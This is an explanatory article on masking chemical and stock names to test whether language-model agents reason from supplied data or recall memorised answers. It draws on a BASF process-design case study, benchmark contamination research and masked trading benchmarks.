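# Masking component names to test whether language-model agents reason from supplied data or recall what they know

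## Recall, knowledge and reasoning in a model's answer

Masking tests what a language model's answer is based on. An evaluator replaces the names in a problem with neutral labels such as A and B, keeps every number the same, and gives the original and masked versions to the same model. Because only the names differ, any difference in the answers comes from them, apart from chance variation between runs.

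A chemical engineer might ask an AI agent to design a process for separating acetone from chloroform, two common solvents, and supply measured data on how they boil, alone and mixed. The engineer could then send the same request and data in a fresh session, but call the liquids "A" and "B". Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues (2026) gave the lettered version of this task to an agent at the chemical company BASF in *Context is all you need*. The two requests pose the same problem, but they may be quite different for a language model, because the names "acetone" and "chloroform" appear together in textbooks, papers and student exercises, some of which contain the answer.

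### The chemistry of the example

A liquid's boiling point at a given pressure indicates how readily it turns to vapour. Distillation uses differences in boiling point to separate liquids, as Processing Magazine's *Extractive distillation* explains. When a mixture boils, the vapour usually contains a higher proportion of the lower-boiling liquid than the mixture did. Condensing that vapour and boiling it again raises the proportion further. An industrial column repeats this over a stack of stages until the lower-boiling liquid leaves nearly pure at the top and the higher-boiling one leaves at the bottom.

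Ordinary distillation does not fully separate acetone and chloroform. At atmospheric pressure, acetone boils at about 56 °C and chloroform at about 61 °C, but *Control of the Maximum-Boiling Acetone/chloroform Azeotropic Distillation System* (Luyben, 2008) gives about 64 °C for a mixture in which 34% of the molecules are acetone. That mixture is an azeotrope, which means it boils without changing composition. IUPAC's dictionary of chemical terms defines the *azeotropic point* as the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour have the same composition. Once a column reaches that point, more boiling separates nothing further. Even a perfect column could draw off only about 24 moles of pure acetone from 100 moles of a half-and-half mixture. The other 26 moles of acetone would leave at the bottom with all of the chloroform.

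Engineers usually get around this in one of two ways. In pressure-swing distillation, they run two columns at different pressures and pass the azeotrope from one to the other, which works because the azeotrope's composition shifts with pressure. Or they can add an entrainer, a third substance that changes how readily the first two evaporate. For acetone and chloroform, the composition shifts little with pressure, and Schäfer and colleagues note that engineers commonly prefer an entrainer.

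Luyben's process uses dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) for this. Acetone leaves the top of the first column, chloroform and DMSO leave the bottom, and a second column separates those two so that the DMSO can be reused. A plan showing the columns and the streams that connect them is called a flowsheet. FOSSEE, an Indian project that promotes open-source software in education, has posted a worked flowsheet for the 50-50 mixture on the open web. It specifies 22 stages in the first column, 12 in the second, and 164.4 kilomoles of DMSO for every 100 kilomoles of feed.

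SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. Acetone is `CC(=O)C` and chloroform is `ClC(Cl)Cl`. Letters stand for atoms, round brackets enclose branches, an equals sign marks a double bond, and the hydrogens are left out. Many chemistry tests give models these strings instead of names, which hides very little because the string still describes the molecule's structure.

### What a right answer leaves open

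A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until it predicts that text well. These numbers store what the model has learned, but they don't record which document it came from. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools such as a process simulator or a search engine and using what they return. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, says that agents pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

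Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. It inflates scores and cannot be detected from the score alone. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. A language model is even harder to examine, because its developer has usually not published what the model was trained on.

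Sometimes a model's output clearly shows that test questions leaked into its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test on four base models, which have completed only the first and largest stage of training. The testers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test. Across all its runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, together with the official solutions. In one problem it kept the original's misspelling "examble".

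The model scored 100% on HumanEval, but under 4% when every leaked problem was marked wrong. Neither score measures its programming ability, because recalled answers count as skill in the first, and the second is accurate only if the model could not have solved any leaked problem by itself. A capable programmer who had also seen the answers would get the same two scores.

Most cases are less blatant, because the model blends what it remembers with what it has been given. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, asked the model Claude to rank possible drug targets for colorectal cancer from a table of measurements on 100 genes. With the names showing, the well-known cancer gene KRAS came first, and the model's stated reasons included the success of drugs that block it, which was nowhere in the table. With the same row labelled "Gene_088", it came fifth. Both rankings are defensible. Nobody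 could have told from the named ranking alone how much the name had contributed, even with that stray fact about drugs as a clue. (Cuccarese ran each version once per cancer, so some of the four places may be chance.)

### Four sources of an answer

A model can answer the acetone and chloroform problem using instance recall, substance knowledge, method knowledge or inference from the supplied data, and will often combine them.

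Instance recall means reproducing a remembered answer to the particular problem posed. An agent does this when it writes down Luyben's DMSO process, or FOSSEE's 22 and 12 stages, because it saw them in training. A task's label alone can trigger recall. Qin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?*, point to a benchmark in which an agent must search for high-scoring molecules, but 14 of the 23 task labels name a drug or its biological target. One label is "celecoxib_rediscovery", so a model that remembers the structure of celecoxib, a painkiller, can answer without searching.

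The digits of a model's answer are evidence of whether it recalled a single value or estimated it. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, asked nine models for 45 boiling points listed on Wikipedia. A model that is estimating will often get the first digit right but match later digits only by chance, about one time in ten. When the first two digits of an answer matched the listed value, the third also matched 84% of the time, which is very hard to explain except by recall.

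Substance knowledge consists of facts that a model has learned about a named thing, such as that benzene is toxic or that acetone and chloroform form an azeotrope. Unlike instance recall, it doesn't require a stored answer to the problem. Busch and colleagues also had the models predict how well 1,000 compounds dissolve in water, given only the SMILES strings. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.78 with the measured values, but when the first two digits matched, the third did so only 12% of the time, close to chance. The models apparently had a rough idea of which molecules dissolve and were not recalling stored values, though Busch and colleagues caution that an imprecise memory of the values could produce similar results.

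Method knowledge covers general techniques that apply whatever the components are called, such as pressure-swing distillation. If an agent finds that the azeotrope of A and B shifts between 1 and 10 bar, it can propose two columns at different pressures without knowing what A and B are. But it learned the technique in training, from worked examples about real liquids, so a good answer to the lettered problem doesn't prove that it reasoned without prior knowledge.

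Inference from supplied data is the part of an answer that is specific to the problem. Given boiling points of 56 and 61 °C for A and B, an azeotrope at 64 °C with 34% of A, and a feed with 50% of A, an agent can conclude that the azeotrope will collect at the bottom of the column and that pure A, but no pure B, will come off the top. This conclusion also relies on general rules about distillation columns, so inference and knowledge of methods are hard to separate in design work.

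Busch and colleagues propose a similar scheme for predicting the properties of molecules. It runs from direct memorisation, through learned relations between structure and property, to two grades of in-context learning, in which the model infers a pattern from examples in the prompt without further training. The lower grade uses only the patterns in the examples, while the higher grade uses general chemistry to interpret them. The scheme has no separate category for method knowledge, presumably because predicting a number takes less technique than designing a plant.

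An agent with web access could also look up the answer on FOSSEE's page during the test. Angulo and colleagues call this "acquired" contamination and treat it as a property of the individual run, so a benchmark's makers cannot rule it out in advance. The evaluator has to cut off the network or read the agent's logs.

How much this counts against a model depends on the claim being tested. Angulo and colleagues treat earlier exposure as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without using the ability it is supposed to show. An engineer who uses an agent at work wants it to know that benzene is toxic, but an evaluator testing how the same agent would handle a new solvent that nobody has published on needs to prevent it from using that kind of knowledge.

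### Masking and the named-masked gap

Masking, then, means replacing names that a model may know with neutral labels. The named run is the task with its real names, the masked run is the same task given to the same model with the labels, and the named-masked gap is the difference in score:

named-masked gap = score of the named run − score of the masked run

An agent that solved 18 of 20 tasks with names and 13 of the same 20 with letters would have a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap can also be negative, if what a model recalls about a substance leads it to a wrong answer.

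Masking component names can remove instance recall and substance knowledge, because both depend on recognising the components. The model keeps its method knowledge and can still reason from the supplied data. It can therefore score well on masked problems while relying heavily on its training, as long as it is using learned technique. A wide gap between named and masked scores does not show whether the model remembered Luyben's flowsheet or knew useful facts about chloroform, since masking removes both.

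The labels also have to replace everything that identifies the substance, including task titles, file names and SMILES strings. Busch and colleagues tested their masking on boiling points that the models had memorised. Hiding only the property's name did not protect against recall. Recall fell to chance only when they also altered the target values and scrambled the SMILES strings.

However, thorough masking can also remove information that a chemist would properly use. Cuccarese gives systematic chemical names as an example. A trained reader can tell from "1,4-dioxane", but not from "B", that the molecule is a ring with two oxygen atoms on opposite sides.

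Cuccarese compares masking to blinding in clinical trials, where patients and doctors are not told who received the drug and who received the placebo. Both methods withhold a fact that could bias a judgement. But a blinded trial withholds it from both groups, whereas masking compares a run with the names hidden to a run with the names shown.

The more serious difference is that the data can reveal the hidden names. The organisers of a trial can make the placebo look and taste like the drug because they aren't measuring its look or taste, though patients sometimes guess from the side effects. An evaluator can't disguise a masked liquid's boiling points, because the model needs them to solve the problem, and two liquids that boil at 56 and 61 °C and form an azeotrope at 64 °C can be identified from a solvent handbook. Genes have the same weakness. Cuccarese warns that a mutation rate of 42%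 in colorectal cancer nearly identifies KRAS, even when its name is hidden. If a model works out the hidden names from the data (re-identification), it can again use everything it remembers about them, and a small named-masked gap is no longer evidence that it solved the problem without recall.

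## A process-design agent tested with chemicals named A, B and C

The acetone and chloroform task, in which letters replaced the chemicals' names, comes from five case studies that Schäfer and colleagues published in March 2026. They tested whether language models could plan a chemical process and build it in the simulator that BASF's engineers use. They masked the names as a precaution and did not set out to measure the effect of masking, which limits what their results can show about recall.

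### Two agents and their tools

Schäfer and colleagues split the work between two agents. The design agent decides which reactors, columns and recycle streams a process needs, and describes each unit with estimated flows. The modelling agent turns that description into an input file for Chemasim, BASF's in-house process simulator, adding one unit at a time and running the simulation after every change. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Schäfer and colleagues considered the best model for the job at the time.

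Masking matters for the design agent because a remembered flowsheet could influence its choices. The agent received a prompt of a few sentences, the feed, and tools for looking up how the liquids behave. One tool takes a mixture and a pressure and returns every azeotrope, with its composition and boiling point. Another returns miscibility gaps, the ranges of composition in which liquids separate into two layers, as oil and water do. For processes with a reaction, the agent could read the list of reactions from the project files. It could also write Python code, which it used mainly for mass balances, the calculations that make sure whatever enters a process also leaves it.

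The agent received no instructions on how to solve the problems, but it did receive guiding questions about whether azeotropes prevent a clean split, what a different pressure would do, whether an added material or a miscibility gap could help, and whether all the units are necessary. It then had to criticise its own design and suggest alternatives. Asking about the effect of pressure comes close to suggesting pressure-swing distillation, and asking about added materials points to entrainers, so some of the method knowledge in the answers may have come from the prompt.

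Schäfer and colleagues masked the component names so that the design agent "cannot use specific knowledge about the components and the respective processes". This covers both knowledge of the substances and recall of a particular process. They also withheld Chemasim's documentation and worked examples from this agent so that it would not borrow a design from them.

The prompts in the article identify the chemicals only by letter, but the tools calculate with the properties of the real liquids, so a real name could remain in a tool's output, the reaction file or elsewhere in the project folder. An agent that writes its own code can open files that nobody meant it to read. Checking for such leaks requires searching the system prompts, files and logs for the real names.

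The letters stood for the following substances.

| Case | A | B | C | D | E | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ethylene | benzene | ethylbenzene | diethylbenzene | – | working design |
| 2a | n-propanol | benzene | – | – | – | working design |
| 2b | acetone | chloroform | – | – | – | working design |
| 3 | water | 1,4-dioxane | benzene | dimethyl carbonate | – | working design, using C |
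| 4 | water | pyridine | dimethyl carbonate | n-octanol | toluene | chose C; no workable plan without it |
| 5 | n-propanol | benzene | toluene | – | – | no workable plan |

### Making ethylbenzene

In the first case, the agent has to design a process that produces 1,000 kg/h of ethylbenzene (C). Ethylene (A) reacts with benzene (B) to form C, but some of the C reacts with more A to form diethylbenzene (D). A second reactor can turn D back into C by reacting it with plenty of B. Schäfer and colleagues based the case on a process Luyben published in 2011.

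The prompt supplied most of the chemistry, including the temperature and pressure of both reactors, the proportions of the ingredients and how much would react. It also included the fact that D could be converted back, but only once it was very pure. The agent still had to arrange the separation, keeping the bottom of every column at or below 120 °C.

B, C and D form no azeotropes, and at 1 bar they boil at about 80, 136 and 183 °C. The columns must therefore run below atmospheric pressure to stay within the temperature limit. The agent set the first column to 0.5 bar, where C boils at 112 °C, and recycled the B from its top to the reactors. It set the second to 0.12 bar, where D boils at 113 °C, to separate C from D. Its estimated flows closely matched the full simulation.

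The design is correct, but the test is weak because the agent hardly needed to remember Luyben's process to produce it. Once the reactions are settled and there are no azeotropes, a chemical engineering student would also separate the components in order of boiling point.

### From azeotrope data to two columns

The case of n-propanol and benzene leaves more for the agent to work out. The feed was 250 kg/h of each, and the prompt told the agent to avoid vacuum and stay below 130 °C. The boiling points, in °C, were these:

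| Pressure | A | B | Azeotrope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bar | 79.8 | 58.8 | 56.8 |
| 1 bar | 97.1 | 79.7 | 76.1 |
| 2 bar | 116.7 | 103.9 | 98.1 |
| 5 bar | 147.1 | 142.7 | 131.9 |

At every pressure the azeotrope boils below both pure liquids, so it leaves at the top of a column, and whichever liquid the feed has in surplus comes out pure at the bottom. A feed with equal masses of the two is about 57% A and 43% B by number of molecules. The azeotrope is mostly B. Chemeo, a database of chemical properties, lists measurements apparently taken at 50 °C. The vapour holds slightly more n-propanol (A) than the liquid when the liquid is 12% n-propanol, and slightly less when it is 17%, so the azeotrope lies between the two. The feed has far more A than that, so a first column can deliver pure A at the bottom while all of the B leaves at the top in the azeotrope.

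To get pure B, the agent used the fact that the azeotrope contains more A at higher pressure. Suppose it contains about 20% A in the first column and 30% in the higher-pressure second column. The 20% mixture entering the second column has less A than the azeotrope there, so the surplus B comes out pure at the bottom. The 30% azeotrope leaves at the top and goes back to the first column.

The order of the columns matters. If the high-pressure column came first, the second column would receive a mixture with 30% A at a pressure where the azeotrope has 20%. A would again be in surplus, so the columns would produce no pure B.

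A mass balance then gives the size of the recycle. For every 100 moles of feed, 43 moles of B must leave the second column. If R moles return to the first column, the second must take in R + 43. All the A that enters the second column leaves in the recycle, so

0.20 × (R + 43) = 0.30 × R

which gives R = 86. If the azeotrope shifted by only 5 percentage points, to 25%, R would double to 172. A small shift makes the process expensive, because the plant has to boil the same liquid again and again.

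The agent ran the first column at 1 bar. It may simply have been following instructions, since the prompt Schäfer and colleagues give for this mixture rules out vacuum. They treat the choice as a sensible decision because they say the prompt would have allowed 0.5 bar, but that limit is in the prompt for acetone and chloroform. The design worked in simulation, with a somewhat larger recycle than the agent had estimated because the simulated columns don't separate perfectly.

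A model can learn the technique itself from examples with other liquids. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project, a collection of interactive teaching examples, illustrates it with acetonitrile and water, whose azeotrope moves from 70.4% to 64.1% as the pressure rises from about 1 to 2.8 bar. The agent still had to infer from the data which column comes first and where each product leaves.

Acetone and chloroform test that inference a little harder, because their azeotrope boils above both pure liquids. Everything is reversed: the azeotrope collects at the bottom, the pure products leave at the top, and the high-pressure column comes first. The agent got all of this right, so it wasn't copying one fixed arrangement from case to case. (Textbooks do cover both kinds of azeotrope.)

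The resulting process is still poor. The azeotrope shifts so little with pressure that the agent planned a recycle of about twice the feed, and in simulation the recycle grew to more than three times the feed. The second column needed 120 stages and a reflux ratio of 40, meaning that 40 parts of condensed liquid return to the column for every part drawn off. An entrainer would be the usual choice, but the agent could use only the components already in the project. It could not have proposed Luyben's DMSO process even if it had recognised the liquids and remembered the flowsheet. The case is therefore no evidence that masking stopped the agent from recalling that process.

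### Choosing benzene without knowing it

In the third case, the agent could choose an entrainer. The feed was 1,000 kg/h each of water (A) and 1,4-dioxane (B), a common solvent. *Topology-Based Initialization for the Optimization-Based Design of Heteroazeotropic Distillation Processes* (Kruber and Skiborowski, 2022) gives the azeotrope of water and dioxane as 47.2% dioxane, boiling at 87.5 °C. The prompt fixed the pressure, which ruled out pressure-swing distillation, and the project offered two possible entrainers, C and D.

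The standard technique here is heteroazeotropic distillation. Engineers add a liquid, called an entrainer, that mixes poorly with water but forms a low-boiling azeotrope with it. The water and entrainer leave together at the top of the column, and dioxane leaves at the bottom. The top vapor is condensed and settles into two layers in a tank called a decanter. The watery layer is the second product, and the entrainer layer goes back to the column.

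The agent compared the miscibility gaps. A and C split into two almost pure layers, while the layers of A and D would have needed further purification. The agent chose C and designed a process with one column and a decanter. Schäfer and colleagues had to insist on a margin in the amount of C, because the agent was aiming for a perfect split that would have been hard to reach in the simulator.

C was benzene, which causes leukaemia, and D was dimethyl carbonate, a far less toxic solvent. Schäfer and colleagues point out that the agent could not consider hazards with the names hidden, and that C was clearly better on the data it had. This is a drawback of masking, because an engineer who asked for this design would want to hear about the cancer risk before anything else, and the masked agent could not warn of it.

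It's less clear how seeing the names would have changed the choice. Benzene is the entrainer in Kruber and Skiborowski's published design. An agent that saw the names might have rejected benzene as toxic, or it might have chosen benzene because it is used in the literature. The masked agent had a good reason in the data to choose benzene, so its agreement with the literature is not evidence of recall. If it had recognised C as benzene, it might well have mentioned the toxicity, and its choice of C is slight evidence that it had not recognised it.

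The layout of the process is slight evidence too. Kruber and Skiborowski remove part of the water in one column without an entrainer, and the rest in a second column with benzene and a decanter. The agent's first design had only one column. It arrived at two after Schäfer and colleagues asked it to cut operating costs by reducing throughput, even if that required more equipment. They wrote that prompt to steer it towards the published design, which they expected to need over 60% less energy. The agent therefore reached two columns with help from people who knew the published design, and masking component names doesn't prevent that kind of help.

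In a third prompt, Schäfer and colleagues let the agent change the pressure, and it strongly preferred pressure-swing distillation. They did not compare costs, so this preference remains untested. Kruber and Skiborowski describe an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which an improved heteroazeotropic process cost about 43% less than pressure-swing distillation for a feed with an added impurity.

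### Two harder mixtures

To separate water (A) from pyridine (B), the agent could choose from three candidate entrainers: dimethyl carbonate (C), n-octanol (D) and toluene (E). Toluene is the one used in the literature. The agent always picked C, which Schäfer and colleagues call the most viable of the three, although the watery layer would need extra purification. The agent began to have problems when they ruled C out.

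The agent then turned to D, starting with a sound plan to wash the pyridine out of the water with octanol and distil the rest. It always abandoned this plan at some point for extractive distillation with octanol, which doesn't work for this mixture. It never proposed a two-column process with toluene, though Schäfer and colleagues say it would be viable. Toluene forms an additional azeotrope with pyridine, and the agent either thought this ruled the process out or overlooked it.

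An agent that had recognised water and pyridine and remembered the published process should have chosen E, especially with C forbidden. It never did, which is weak evidence against instance recall. The agent could have identified the liquids without remembering the flowsheet, or it could have remembered toluene but rejected it because of the extra azeotrope. These runs also don't show what it would have remembered if it had been given the names.

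A program with no knowledge of chemistry has solved a version of the problem, so missing names alone don't explain the failure. In *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge*, Göttl, Pirnay and colleagues (2023) used trial and error to train a neural network that had read no text. The network placed columns, decanters and recycles in a simulator and received a score for each finished flowsheet. For pyridine and water, it learned to use toluene, and it completely separated a feed from the literature containing 10% pyridine.

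Across 49 different feeds of pyridine and water, the network achieved complete separation in 24% to 70% of cases, depending on how Göttl and colleagues scored the designs and searched for them. Even in the worst setting, 91.6% of the material came out pure on average. The comparison with the BASF agent is not quite fair, because toluene was the only solvent available, the columns were idealised, and the network was trained on 50,000 randomly chosen feeds from the four mixtures in the test. But the result does show that the behaviour of the liquids is enough to find a toluene process, without names or literature.

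Limited knowledge of the method may explain more of the failure. The mixture of water, pyridine and toluene has three azeotropes, while the mixture of water, dioxane and benzene has only two. Kruber and Skiborowski cite a survey in which about 21% of mixtures had the two-azeotrope pattern and 8.4% had the three-azeotrope pattern. If textbooks and papers follow similar proportions, a model will have seen fewer worked examples of the three-azeotrope kind, which it failed on. Schäfer and colleagues also say that the harder cases go beyond most published ones.

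The fifth case is more worrying because the agent had already used both ideas it needed. The feed contained n-propanol (A), benzene (B) and toluene (C). A forms one azeotrope with B and another with C. On a map of all mixtures of the three, a line between those azeotropes marks a distillation boundary, which an ordinary column cannot cross. The feed lay on the side of the boundary where such a column cannot produce pure C.

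The solution is to add extra B, which moves the mixture across the boundary. A column can then remove pure C at the bottom, leaving a mixture of A and B. Pressure-swing distillation separates that mixture, as the agent had shown in case 2a, and some of the B goes back to the start. Schäfer and colleagues describe the first step as highly comparable to case 3, where an added component also moves the feed across a boundary. The only difference is that here the added component is already in the feed.

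The agent didn't find this solution, even after a hint to consider recycling pure components. It proposed adding extra C instead. That also carries the mixture across the boundary, but removing C again moves the mixture straight back until it stops at the boundary, with a larger share of C than the original feed had. Adding B works because it changes the ratio of B to A, which adding C does not.

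Masking does not easily explain this mistake, because benzene's toxicity has no bearing on it and the agent could have caught it with the kind of mass balance it was already running in Python. The agent seems to have failed to infer that a technique it could use in the usual setting also applied in a slightly different one. The tools may have contributed, since they returned azeotropes and miscibility gaps but did not map the boundaries, so the agent had to work out the geometry from lists of numbers. Schäfer and colleagues recommend adding tools that identify these regions and check whether a split is possible. They also doubt that future models will handle still more complex mixtures, but two failures by one model from early 2026 are weak evidence for that.

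### What the five cases cannot settle

The largest omission is a run with the real names. Schäfer and colleagues masked every case and did not repeat any with the names shown, so their results can't establish how much masking affected the agent's choices. The agent might have chosen toluene for pyridine if it had seen the word "pyridine", or the names might have made no difference except for benzene.

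Other work on process simulation has the opposite problem, because it gives the agent the chemicals' real names. Liang, Groll and Sin (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-Friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.0 the names water and methanol. A later system, *CRAFTS* (2026), uses prompts that name benzene and toluene. Comparing those results with BASF's would not isolate the effect of masking, because the tasks, models and simulators all differ. That requires a single experiment with both named and masked runs, like the one in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026).

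Schäfer and colleagues also did not test whether the agent had identified the chemicals behind the letters, though it may have been able to recognize n-propanol and benzene from their boiling points of 97.1 and 79.7 °C at 1 bar. Asking the agent to name A and B at the end of each session would have been an easy first check.

The researchers give no success counts. They write that the agent "always" chose C for pyridine and "never" proposed E, so they evidently ran that case several times, but they don't say how many. They also mention that the agent's choice of column pressure varied somewhat. For the successful cases, readers cannot tell whether the agent produced a working design every time or once in several attempts. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so any of the successes or failures could be peculiar to that model.

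This design therefore does not rule out any of the four sources of an answer with certainty. The agent could use instance recall and substance knowledge only if it recognised the liquids, and the unremarked choice of benzene and the absence of toluene both suggest that it did not. Schäfer and colleagues hoped to see inference from the supplied data, and they probably saw a good deal of it in cases 2 and 3.

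The agent could draw on its knowledge of methods throughout, and the paper credits the designs to the thermodynamic analysis together with the agent's "inherent process engineering knowledge". An evaluator who wanted to exclude that knowledge would need something like Göttl and colleagues' network, which started with no techniques and discovered entrainer distillation by practising in a simulator.

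## Whether a masked item can still be identified from its data

In the BASF study, letters replaced the chemicals' names, but the agent's tools still returned their real boiling points and azeotropes. If a model recognises the chemicals from those numbers, neither a high masked score nor a small gap between its named and masked scores rules out recall.

### Working out A, B, C and D

The ethylbenzene case shows how much can be inferred from the numbers. The table compares the boiling points from BASF's tool, at 1 bar, with the usual handbook values, at 1 atmosphere (1.013 bar).

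| Label | Tool, 1 bar (°C) | Substance | Handbook, 1 atm (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −104.0 | ethylene | about −103.7 |
| B | 79.7 | benzene | about 80.1 |
| C | 135.7 | ethylbenzene | about 136.2 |
| D | 183.3 | diethylbenzene | about 181 to 184, depending on the form |

For the first three substances, the values differ by half a degree or less, and the difference in pressure explains most of that.

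B's boiling point alone would leave some doubt about its identity. Cyclohexane boils at about 80.7 °C and butanone, a common solvent, at about 79.6 °C. A is much easier to identify, because very few industrial chemicals boil near −104 °C and ethylene is by far the most common of them. Ethane and propylene, the most likely alternatives, boil at about −89 and −48 °C.

The reactions remove most of the remaining doubt. The project files, which the agent could read, listed A + B → C and A + C → D, so A attaches to B once and then again. They also listed D + B → 2C, in which D transfers its extra A to another molecule of B. Ethylene and benzene react this way in a very large, well-documented industrial process, and no process of similar importance starts from cyclohexane or butanone.

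The agent may also have had the components' molar masses, which are even stronger clues. It would need them to convert between its production target, in kilograms per hour, and the reaction ratios, in moles. The molar masses are about 28, 78, 106 and 134 grams per mole, which many chemistry students would recognise.

A capable model could therefore have identified all four substances, but Schäfer and colleagues did not check whether the agent did. Recognizing them would have helped the agent little in such an easy case. It could matter much more in a task where the published solution is hard to derive.

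### How identification shrinks the gap

Suppose a model identifies a share *q* of the masked items. Let *I* be its score with identification and *U* its score without. Its masked score is then a weighted average:

masked score = q × I + (1 − q) × U

With I = 0.90, U = 0.50 and q = 0.60, the masked score is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. The named run scores 0.90 because the model knows what every item is. The evaluator sees a gap of 0.16, but a mask that worked on every item would have produced a gap of 0.40, so the experiment understates the effect of the names by a factor of 2.5.

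The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − q, so an evaluator who knows q can recover the true gap by dividing by 1 − q. In the example, 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 0.40. This correction stops being useful as q approaches 1, because the observed gap shrinks towards zero however much the names help, and dividing then mostly magnifies noise.

The formula assumes that identification is unrelated to an item's difficulty and to how much its name helps, which is doubtful because models know most about the things they recognise most easily. Suppose 60 of 100 items are famous and 40 are obscure. With names, the model scores 1.00 on the famous items and 0.75 on the obscure ones, for an average of 0.90. Without identification, it scores 0.50 on both. If it identifies all the famous items and none of the obscure ones, its masked score is 0.80 and the observed gap is 0.10. Dividing that gap by 0.40, the share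 of items not identified, gives an estimate of 0.25, but the true gap is 0.40.

The formula also assumes that a model answers an identified item as if it were named, but the model might only weakly suspect what the liquids are, or recognise them after it has settled on a design. Conversely, a model that takes B for "some aromatic solvent" fails a naming test but can still use what it knows about aromatic solvents.

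### Masked share prices

An evaluator needs an estimate of q to use the formula. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to q for AI agents that trade shares. Its benchmark, KTD-FIN, puts an agent in a simulated market with past data on the CSI300, an index of 300 large companies listed in mainland China. The agent sees prices, trading volumes and statistics computed from them, but no news or company accounts.

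Zhu and colleagues masked the stock codes, the dates, both or neither. They then compared the reasons that one model, Step-3.5-Flash, gave for its trades.

| Level | Stock | Date | Typical reasons for a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | real code | real date | brands, sectors and price trends |
| Stock-blind | label | real date | price trends, with vague remarks on valuation |
| Date-blind | real code | day number | sectors, valuation and price trends |
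| Blinded | label | day number | price trends, volatility and losses |

When an agent asks about "asset_0042", the software translates the label into the real code, looks up the data, and converts every code and date in the result back to its masked form before the agent sees it. Each label refers to the same asset throughout a run, so the agent can follow a holding from day to day, but Zhu and colleagues reshuffle the labels between runs. The agent sees real returns and volatilities. One identifying field, the section of the stock exchange on which a share trades, also stays visible because it determines how far the price may move in a day.

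A chemical agent needs the same kind of translation layer. It should be able to ask for the azeotropes of A and B without seeing a real name in the answer, an error message or a file path. Reshuffling the labels would also help. In the BASF study, benzene was B in three of the five cases, so an agent with any memory of earlier sessions could have combined the clues.

Zhu and colleagues then tested the mask by giving ten leading models the masked data for 200 stock-date pairs. They asked each model for its five best guesses at the stock, together with the date, sector and exchange section. The table shows the best result any model achieved on each measure.

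| What the model recovered | Best of ten models | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, first guess | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Stock, within five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Date, within 7 trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Stock within five guesses and date within 7 days | 1.5% | 0.0% |

They conclude that the mask effectively prevents the models from recalling information about the stocks. That is fair for the stock names, since even the best model identified only 3.0%, or about six in 200. But that is ten times what guessing would give, so the data contain some clues.

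The dates are a bigger weakness. The CSI300 rose 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024, so a model that recognised the period could have profited by buying almost any stock in the index, without identifying any company. The 1.5% for identifying stock and date together therefore understates this risk. The attacking models also saw only one day's data at a time. An agent that carries information forward could collect more clues about the same label over months of trading.

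Masking clearly changed what the agents wrote. With real codes, Step-3.5-Flash called the drinks company Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and justified other purchases by their sectors, though the data contained no such information. When labels replaced the codes, it cited only figures such as a stock's 20-day return and its volatility. Zhu and colleagues emphasize a run with real codes in which it mentioned a jump in a chipmaker's price on 18 October, but this example is less convincing because daily prices would have shown the jump.

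In another version of the task, the agent received a list of stocks with no market data. Real codes alone were enough to make it trade, with a median loss of 0.16%, but it kept all its money in cash when it saw labels instead.

When the agents had market data and research tools, masking had much less effect on their returns. These are median returns over test periods of about 43 trading days:

| Model | Named run | Masked run | Named-masked gap (points) |
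|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | −2.11% | −1.83% | −0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% | 1.28 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% | 1.04 |

Three models did about a percentage point worse without names, and one did slightly better. These differences are small compared with the market's movements, which ranged from −6.5% to +24.3% across the periods. If q is about 3%, the observed gap is 97% of the true one by the formula, so failed masking cannot explain the absence of a large effect from the stock names. The agents apparently remembered a good deal about these companies but could not make much money from it.

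The comparison also shows why an evaluator shouldn't judge recall from stated reasons alone. Step-3.5-Flash gave very different reasons in the two conditions and earned nearly the same return. The names certainly shaped its explanations, but they may have had little to do with which shares it bought. (Returns can hide changes in behaviour as well: Claude Opus 4.7 traded more than three times as heavily with labels as with names.)

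A good score doesn't prove skill, even when the mask is reliable. In a longer masked test, from January 2024 to April 2026, five of the ten agents beat the index. Zhu and colleagues split each agent's return into the parts due to the whole market, general styles such as buying recent winners, and picking individual stocks. Stock picking contributed +0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and lowered the returns of the other nine.

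### Masked company news

Text is much harder to mask than prices. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) used a language model to remove company names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements chief executives made on calls with investors, a method called entity neutering. From the masked statements, GPT-4o still identified the company for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for at least 85% of the calls by each of four other large technology companies.

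One statement came from the furniture company Ethan Allen. The masked version no longer contained the company's name, but it still mentioned order backlogs, a retail division and design centres. The business was distinctive enough that GPT-4o correctly named the company, the quarter and the year.

GPT-4o identified 66% of calls by large companies, 41% by medium-sized ones and 31% by small ones. It was also more accurate for larger companies when Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it for past share prices by company name. This pattern breaks the first assumption of the mixture formula, because the model was more likely to identify the companies it could recall the most about.

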